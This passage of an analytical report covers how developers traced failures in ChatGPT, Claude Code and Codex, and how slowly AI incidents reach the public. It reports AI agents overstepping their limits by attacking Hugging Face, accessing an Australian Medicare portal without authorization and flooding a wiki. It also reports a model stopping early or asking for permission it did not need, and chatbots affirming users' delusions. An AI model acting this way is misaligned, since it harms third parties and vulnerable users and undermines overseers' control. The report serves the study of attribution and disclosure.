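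The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the mental health and emotional reliance tests from its existing models' failures, as it had its earlier benchmarks. Two equally good models might each fail on 30% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up only of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer 70%. OpenAI also trained the new model toward the same definitions of a good response that it used in scoring.

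Independent groups also found an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to particular conditions, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI tested conversations that imitated mental health crises and also found a significant improvement, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

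eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reports that psychologists from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK found that the free version of ChatGPT-5 still sometimes gave dangerous advice to people in distress. This finding doesn't show whether GPT-5 performs better than GPT-4o.

An audit of 59 language models suggests that the problem is not limited to one company. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, found that expressions of intimacy toward users increased rapidly in mid-2024, when GPT-4o and some of its competitors came out (cited in Tuquero, 2025). This fits the view that the training of newer models changed how they treated users, but a model can use an intimate tone without confirming a delusion.

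Comparing the late-March version of GPT-4o with its predecessor would show whether that update made the model more likely to confirm delusions, but none of these studies does this. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, so outsiders can no longer easily run the comparison. Testing single replies would also miss much of the problem if it builds up over hundreds of messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations, with a simulated user who can respond to what the model writes. The tests' value depends on whether the simulated users are as suggestible as real people in distress.

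### What remains in dispute

Those who attribute the illness to the user can fairly argue that nobody has shown psychosis to be more common among ChatGPT users than among similar people who don't use it. The known cases come through journalists, lawyers and support groups, which attract people who already blame the chatbot. Even a transcript full of terrible replies doesn't show whether that person would have become ill without them.

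This argument doesn't excuse the replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite mental health professionals who say that 5–15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, which would be 25 million to 75 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users. A general-purpose product has to work for them too. A newer model responded better to comparable conversations, which shows that GPT-4o's failures were at least partly avoidable. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. That is relevant to how ChatGPT behaved overall, but it doesn't make any harmful reply in the same transcript acceptable.

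The evidence is therefore strong enough to conclude that the model is partly responsible for confirming users' delusions, but not to estimate how many people it made ill. The lawsuits may eventually help establish the cause in individual cases. By February 2026, a California court had coordinated some of them into a single proceeding, and OpenAI has submitted Raine's full transcripts under seal. Experts could replay the conversations if they had records of which model version wrote each reply and if OpenAI has kept the old versions.

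## Deciding whether the cause is the model or a bug

Replaying a saved conversation can show that the system gives a bad answer regardless of the user's state of mind, but not which part of the system caused it. For example, a programming assistant might start editing files without reading them first, and several causes would look the same to the user. Training may have rewarded finishing quickly, so the habit is in the model's weights. A server may be garbling the model's output. The application may be deleting the model's earlier reasoning, or someone may have lowered the setting that controls how long the model thinks.

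### Tests that separate the layers

Which layers a test can rule out depends on the part that the engineer changes.

| Test | If the fault disappears | If the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same request through the API, without the application | The application or one of its settings is the cause | The cause is in the weights or the serving layer |
| Run the same model on another company's cloud platform | The first platform's serving layer is the cause | The cause is in the weights or in software that both platforms share |
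| Run an older model in the same application | The cause is in the new weights or in how the application handles them | The cause is probably in the application or the serving layer |
| Restore the previous setting | The setting is the cause | The cause is elsewhere |
| Remove one line of the system prompt | That line is the cause, perhaps together with others | Another line or another layer is the cause |

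The API test is easy to do badly because an application sends the model much more than the user's sentence. It also sends the system prompt, the conversation so far, and instructions about how to process them. An engineer who pastes only the sentence into the API changes all of these at once. If the model then answers well, the engineer learns that the fault lies somewhere in what the application adds, but not which part is responsible.

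A rare fault also takes many trials to find. If 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, an engineer must send 373 fresh requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Even then, the faulty server may return an answer that looks fine.

### Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025

Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025, and Anthropic began investigating late that month. It eventually found three faults, all in the serving layer, according to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

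The first bug began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

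More people were affected than those percentages suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others had none.

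The second fault came from a configuration error that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

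The third fault had a longer history and affected how Claude chooses each token. A model computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random from the likeliest. Claude runs across many chips, so finding the likeliest tokens means comparing numbers from different chips. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the cause. The workaround had been hiding another bug in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

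| Fault | Start | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4, reaching all of Anthropic's own platform by September 16 and Amazon's by September 18 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

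The corruption lasted eight days and the routing error lasted 30, probably in large part because Thai characters in an English answer are far easier to recognize as a fault than a slightly worse answer. But Anthropic was also already investigating, or about to start, when the corruption began.

On September 9, Anthropic listed two resolved bugs on its status page. It published a full account of all three bugs on September 17, 43 days after the routing error began.

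### Why it took a month

Among the reasons Anthropic gives for the delay is that its evaluations did not pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of misrouted requests would also have made the problem harder to detect. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than normal ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by 0.16 points. On a 1,000-question test where a healthy system gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by 1.3 points. Even in the worst hour, the score would have fallen by 3.2 points, about two and a half times the typical chance variation. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which matters because an evaluation that bypasses the production router can't detect a routing error, however many questions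 it contains.

The complaints looked random because the faults overlapped and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Overlap also weakens the most natural test, which is to undo a change and see whether complaints stop. When Anthropic reversed the corrupting change on September 2, the other two faults were still active, so anyone watching the total number of complaints could have concluded that the reversal had achieved little.

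Sorting the complaints by platform would have pointed to the serving layer before anyone understood the mechanism, provided that enough complaints came from each platform. A fault in the weights would have appeared on every platform, but the corruption never appeared on Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

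Anthropic's privacy rules were another obstacle. They limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not see the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Finally, Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load balancing change, but nobody immediately made the connection because the change was routine. The exact match in dates makes this the hardest of the reasons to excuse in hindsight, but a service that makes many routine changes every day will have several such matches in any week, most of them coincidences.

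The compiler fault was hard to pin down even after engineers knew roughly where to look. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so switching on a tool to find the bug could make it disappear. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so the cause for that model is still a reasonable guess.

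InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an outside engineer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code). Anthropic's test for the compiler bug printed its results without checking them, and the company's plans relied mostly on better evaluations. Hearn's criticism is reasonable because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, and an automatic comparison with those results could have detected the bug without any complaints from users. But it would have worked only if someone had thought to include the batch sizes that triggered the bug.

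### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints concerned only Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026), the company could immediately confirm that the API and the serving layer were working properly. This narrowed the cause to the product layer, where three separate changes had each made the assistant worse.

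The earliest change was deliberate. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort, which governs how long the model reasons, to high. Some users then waited so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium, after internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. It explained the change in a dialog inside the program and in the release notes, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces. Anyone who had read either notice could have set the effort back to high and compared the results the same day.

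Most users kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company later called lowering the default the wrong tradeoff and dates its reversal to April 7. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that this reversal covered business customers and people who pay for the API. Subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got the high default back only in the week of April 20, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), so the lower default lasted about seven weeks for them instead of five.

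The second change introduced a bug. On March 26 Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Because of the repeated clearing, the system also had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

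Nobody had caught this bug in human or automated code review, several kinds of test, or daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the engineers investigating it. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

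Some people routinely work in idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A tester who starts a fresh session for every trial would never have triggered the bug.

The third change came on April 16 with the launch of Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation), using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6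 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks completed, a comparison needs about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual statistical threshold. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number. When a team runs many evaluations, one of them will sometimes show a drop by chance. This drop is more convincing because it appeared with two models.

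Outside measurements varied much more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A fault in the product layer could explain this difference between the companies' results if Veracode ran its tests outside Claude Code, but the two companies also measured different things.

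### The Laurenzo audit and Anthropic's first reply

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. She filed it on Claude Code's public GitHub page on April 2, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences. The complaint rested on an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. benvanik (2026), a programmer who posted the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, explains that Claude produced the analysis from his data.

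| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 – March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The audit also estimated that the median length of the model's reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month. The session files then stopped including the text of the reasoning, which was hidden in 1.5% of blocks on March 5 and in all of them by March 12. Each block still had a signature, and in 7,146 earlier blocks the signature's length had closely tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.971). The audit linked the drop in quality to the hiding of the reasoning.

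Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and copied his answer to Hacker News as bcherny. He must have written it before April 7, since he described the return to high effort for business customers as something Anthropic was going to test. He explained that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, and that someone analyzing local files could wrongly take the missing text to mean that the model hadn't reasoned. He attributed the reduction in reasoning to two changes. The first was "adaptive thinking", which Opus 4.6 had used since February 9 and which lets the model vary how long it reasons. The second was the medium effort default, which he dated to March 3. Further down the thread he called the complaint "a fairly clear default effort issue".

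Files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 1.6 in the week of March 30, and about two thirds of that fall had happened by the last week of February. Hiding the reasoning can't explain the February fall, because all of the reasoning was still visible then. The medium default also came too late, so adaptive thinking is the only one of these changes whose timing fits.

The audit has weaknesses. Its figures for the good period come from about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the period from March 8. API requests also grew from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, partly because benvanik was running many more sessions at once on more projects, and different work may need fewer files read per edit. The press repeated another figure from the audit: a script caught the model trying to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for unnecessary permission 173 times after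 March 8 and never before. But its author wrote the script in response to those incidents, so the earlier zero is weak evidence unless somebody also searched the older files for the same phrases.

The April 23 account confirmed Laurenzo's main claim, that the assistant had become worse, but did not support the audit's explanation. InfoQ found that the symptoms in the audit closely matched the three causes Anthropic gave, although the account does not verify every claim. The reasoning began to disappear from view one day after the effort default changed, so users couldn't tell from the dates alone which change had made the assistant worse.

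Cherny was right that the effort default was part of the problem, but he had defended medium effort as a sweet spot for most users, and Anthropic later disagreed. He also did not mention the memory bug, which was active when he wrote. On April 16, six days after fixing the bug, Anthropic was still telling reporters that it had adjusted the default level of reasoning, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

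An exchange in the Hacker News thread shows how much a few real conversations can help in finding a cause. A user, JamesSwift, who had kept his effort setting at high, posted identifiers that let Cherny look up his sessions. After reading five transcripts, Cherny wrote that "this isn't the effort default". The turns where the model invented details, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, while those with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. JamesSwift did so and reported that the results were still poor.

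In its April 23 account, Anthropic does not mention adaptive thinking or explain a decline in February. The cause of the earliest part of the pattern is therefore still unknown, and may include the change in how the audit's author worked. According to InfoQ, Reddit users have suggested another possible cause, complaining that Claude Code hands subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that they can see this only in a detailed log.

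### The Codex investigation

Sometimes an investigation finds no main cause. In autumn 2025, public complaints grew that OpenAI's Codex had become worse around the launch of its GPT-5-Codex model on September 15. OpenAI saw no sign of this in its own use or in its main product metrics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. They published their findings on October 31 in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). They found no single large fault and believed that several smaller problems and changes in behavior had combined.

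One group of OpenAI engineers spent a working week proposing causes and testing them one at a time. They ran evaluations on each type of hardware and modeled which features of a request predicted whether users came back. Both methods suggested that some older machines performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed those machines.

They also found that a bug in the code restricting which tokens the model may choose could make it switch languages mid-sentence. The symptom resembles the Thai characters in Anthropic's case, and both companies traced the problem to how their software selected tokens. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Someone who starts five sessions a day would encounter it less than once in 80 days on average, so it can't explain a general feeling that Codex had declined.

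Compaction is a better candidate. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex asks the model to summarize it and starts again from the summary. In evaluations, results got worse with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of users' sessions involved compaction. Average quality could therefore fall even if the model and the compaction code stayed the same. People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and OpenAI's evaluations favored simple setups. The evidence for changed use is somewhat mixed, though, because the number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady for several weeks.

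The engineers ruled out several other possible causes. They compared versions of the Codex program, tested two months of prompt changes, and checked whether web search made results worse. They reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API and found that requests now contained two extra line breaks, which proved harmless.

This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check whether the causes together account for the complaints, because Tibo gives few figures for the size of each effect. A team that tests dozens of ideas on a complicated system will probably find some small defects, whether or not those defects caused the complaints. Some of the complaints were presumably the ordinary ones that any growing product receives. The engineers' failure to find one large fault is fairly good evidence against a change that affected everyone, but weaker evidence against a change confined to a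 particular kind of session, like Anthropic's memory bug.

### What shortened attribution

Both companies depended on examples they could trace. Anthropic says that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online made it possible to find and fix the three Claude Code problems. When a user sends a conversation through the feedback command, engineers can also examine it despite the privacy limits that slowed them down in 2025. OpenAI rebuilt its feedback command at the start of the Codex investigation so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that produced the answer. The engineers were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

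A dated change log helps only if it is complete. Anthropic's changelog lists 17 versions of Claude Code between April 1 and April 18, 2026, so a user who knows the day the trouble began can narrow the search to one or two versions. But the entries for April 10 and April 16, which list dozens of changes, omit the memory fix and the new length limit. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked Anthropic to at least tell users when the system prompt changes. Server changes, such as the load balancing change of August 2025, do not appear in a log of program versions.

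Staff can notice a fault if they use the same product as customers. Many at Anthropic had been using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and the company has promised to move more of them to the public version. OpenAI moved all its internal Codex users to the external setup within days of starting its investigation. Using the public version would have exposed Anthropic's staff to the new effort default, but it might not have revealed the memory bug, which was hard to trigger even there. Employees may also work differently from customers, for instance by rarely returning to an old session.

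Removing changes one at a time is the most direct method. If a single change among 17 versions causes a reproducible fault, engineers can find that change in at most five steps by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and so on. The method becomes unreliable when two faults overlap or when part of the system runs on a server that stays on its current version when engineers restore an older version of the program. OpenAI's engineers simplified their search by removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on or off. Sixty independent switches allow about a billion billion combinations, too many to test.

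Changing several things at once can improve results without revealing the cause. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who found that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief after their announced removal. He wrote a script to counter five of Claude Code's bad habits and got better answers. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed all five habits, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the instructions on length were responsible.

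Ablation can miss harm that several lines of a prompt cause together. Anthropic found that its length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines both push the model toward short answers, removing only one leaves the other in force, so each may look harmless. Engineers would have to remove lines in pairs to find such a case, and a 40-line prompt contains 780 pairs.

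## From internal knowledge to public disclosure

Anthropic published its account of the three 2025 serving bugs five days after announcing that it had identified the causes. OpenAI has sometimes taken much longer. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several cases of misbehavior that it first described on September 16, 2026. OpenAI discovered at least two on May 25, one on July 9 and one on August 9, which was 114, 69 and 38 days before it disclosed them. Some of that time may have gone into finding the causes. But once a developer understands a problem, the remaining delay depends mainly on whether anyone else knows about it and whether anyone can make the developer publish.

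### When only the developer knows

When only the developer knows about a problem, it decides whether and when to disclose it. It has reasons to wait. Disclosure may drive away customers or help plaintiffs in a lawsuit, and it makes the developer look worse than rivals that have the same failures but don't disclose them.

OpenAI said it had often delayed its own disclosures so that it could collect several instances in one report or add them to the system card for a new model, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. This practice causes delay even if nobody wants to hide anything. If a developer finds problems at a steady rate and publishes every four months, the average delay is two months.

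Developers tend to publish sooner when outsiders can already see the symptom. OpenAI explained its models' references to goblins one day after Gizmodo reported on the strange instruction in Codex. Publishing early also lets a company describe the problem in its own terms before others do.

In September 2026 OpenAI set itself targets for how quickly to disclose model misalignment. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and investigators then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. Counted from the discovery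 on August 9, the two targets would have fallen on August 17 and August 25. OpenAI published on September 16.

The targets don't cover the cases that matter most to outsiders. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that cases affecting a third party go on the slow track, where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that the company has said its agents' attack on Hugging Face would also have gone on the slow track.

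OpenAI also chooses what to report. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behavior, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. A familiar fault that continues at its old rate, such as falsely claiming to have searched the web, might never qualify, even if it affects far more people than a new one. But OpenAI has promised to publish some reports before it has fully explained the behavior, which should at least warn people earlier.

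### When an injured party knows

An outside organization that detects damage can publish without the developer's consent. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did so on July 16, 2026, after an attack on its systems that lasted from July 11 to July 13. Such a company has good reason to hurry if its customers need to change passwords or check their data, and privacy law may require it to tell them. It also has reasons to wait, because it may not have fixed the vulnerability yet and the news is embarrassing.

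Those harmed often can't identify the cause. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the company's public admission to late July, so the public knew about the attack for several days before learning that a model had misbehaved. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published full reports on August 26, 44 days after the attack ended.

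In another case, the injured party did not know about the incident. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on November 23 at a senator's request.

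| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the access | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
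| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

The email came 83 days after the access, whether both are dated in American or Australian time. Tom's Hardware and others give 84 days because they count from the American date of the access, June 18, to the Australian date of the email.

News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the access while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then reported a security vulnerability to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister,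 admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws in other organizations' software, allows it in some circumstances to inform national cybersecurity bodies as well as the software's owner. OpenAI could therefore probably have also written to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, which might then have learned of the breach up to five days sooner.

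The government then took two weeks to tell the public. On September 18, someone in Gallagher's office who had read about OpenAI's new deadlines asked whether the company was going to disclose the breach. The agency's security chief later wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Such an agreement would have let either side delay the announcement. An injured party that asks for silence can therefore prolong the delay, as a developer can, though the agency had practical reasons for caution. Its staff were still searching logs for signs of further access and working on the portal's code.

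OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (September 28, 2026) apologizes for the access and concedes that the company should have handled its response better.

### Researchers, journalists and lawsuits

Outsiders who find a problem independently can also choose when to disclose it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a report that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published on September 4, 2026. They had found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The researchers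 could reconstruct the episode because the wiki kept a public edit history. Misbehavior in private chats or internal tests rarely leaves evidence that outsiders can examine.

Journalists publish when they consider a story solid enough, and sooner if they expect a competitor to publish it. Checking a claim about a model takes time because the company usually holds the records. Sources inside the company may also hesitate to talk because they could lose their jobs. A request for comment can speed up disclosure, since the company then knows the story will appear with or without its account.

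The plaintiff in a lawsuit chooses when to file, within the legal time limit. Lawyers need time to collect evidence, but an approaching deadline or a similar case can hurry them. The complaint contains only allegations, and the records that could prove the cause may stay sealed, as Adam Raine's full transcripts have. A settlement can also end the case before those records become public. Even so, a lawsuit can prompt a company to explain itself. OpenAI published its account of weaker safeguards in long conversations on the day Raine's parents sued.

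### What the other agent incidents can show

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 incidents dating back to April. If the first happened in April, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. Around September 19, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May, 111 to 141 days earlier. It remains unclear when either company first noticed its incident, so outsiders can't tell whether it was slow to look for the problem or slow to disclose it.

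The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one unauthorized file upload to October 2025. This seems to be an incident that Financial Express lists as discovered on May 25, 2026. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice the upload and almost four more to publish it. A rule requiring publication within a week of discovery would have shortened only the second delay, by most of those four months.

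All these incidents occurred in training or testing, and several involved unreleased models, so there is no release date from which to count a discovery delay. The developer also had unusually good records because it had run the agents itself. With a released product, it may need weeks to find out what happened in a customer's account. The incidents are more useful for comparing how long companies wait to disclose a problem they know about.

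### Reporting deadlines in law

When developers have a legal duty to report, part of the decision is no longer theirs. Four sets of rules now give deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but two of them don't yet bind anyone in practice.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the incident, but the report is due at once when the provider establishes a likely causal link | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Not in practice |
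| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Yes, for companies that signed it |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
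| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Learning of a safety incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, from January 1, 2027 |

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2, 2027, and in some cases to August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Signing the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance with that rule. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York starting date.

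None of these deadlines starts at the occurrence. In the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't document the access until 54 days after it happened, and a deadline that starts at awareness would have allowed all of that time. Suppose OpenAI became aware on August 12 and each rule had applied. The 72-hour rule would have required a report to the authorities by August 15, the five-day rule by August 17 and the 15-day rule by August 27. Those dates are 26, 24 and 14 days before the email of September 10. Even under the strictest rule, the report could have come 57 days after the access, compared with the actual 83.

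Some of these rules also set no time limit on attribution. Under the EU Code, the deadline begins only when a company knows that its model was involved, so a company that knows a customer suffered harm could spend a month deciding whether its model contributed before the deadline begins. Article 73 sets an outer limit of 15 days from awareness of a serious incident, which the Act defines as one to which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly. A provider that has not yet found a link could therefore argue that it isn't aware of a serious incident. Regulators could answer that a reasonable suspicion is enough, a standard that New York's law states more explicitly.

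A reporting deadline that runs from awareness may also discourage a company from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare access because it chose to search what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A developer that never searched would not have faced a deadline. Starting the deadline at occurrence would be unfair, because a company could break the law before it had any means of knowing about the problem. A more sensible remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. Article 72 of the EU Act does this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale.

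Most of the behavior covered in earlier sections would not qualify as an incident under any of these rules. SB 53's definition mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so aggregate Medicare statistics would probably fall outside it. The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit the Code's categories either. Flattering users, leaving tasks unfinished or writing bad code would qualify only if the consequences were unusually serious.

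A report to an authority also need not become public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its annual summaries, which start in 2027, must be anonymous and aggregated. A developer could therefore meet the 15-day deadline and still tell its users nothing. Some secrecy is justified because a report may contain trade secrets or details of an unfixed vulnerability, but reporting to the authority does not by itself shorten the disclosure stage for anyone else. The public benefits mainly indirectly, because the authority can warn people if it thinks the danger justifies it, and a developer that knows this has less reason to expect the problem to stay secret.

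Australia is considering another reporting deadline because of the Medicare case. On November 10, 2026, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behavior. This reporting would cover more than the American laws do because it would not require an injury, but the government has only been asked to consider it. The government did not publish the review's findings. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the length of the reporting period is still unclear and that companies reporting on time would get some protection from penalties. Without such protection, a company may stay silent to avoid being punished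 for what it reports.

Disclosure in Australia is currently voluntary, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. One plausible reason is that requiring every company to report removes the disadvantage of being the only one to publish.

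### Coordinated disclosure

Software security researchers have long used a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and agrees to wait for a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw, but the finder decides when to publish. Many finders will grant an extension if a fix is nearly ready.

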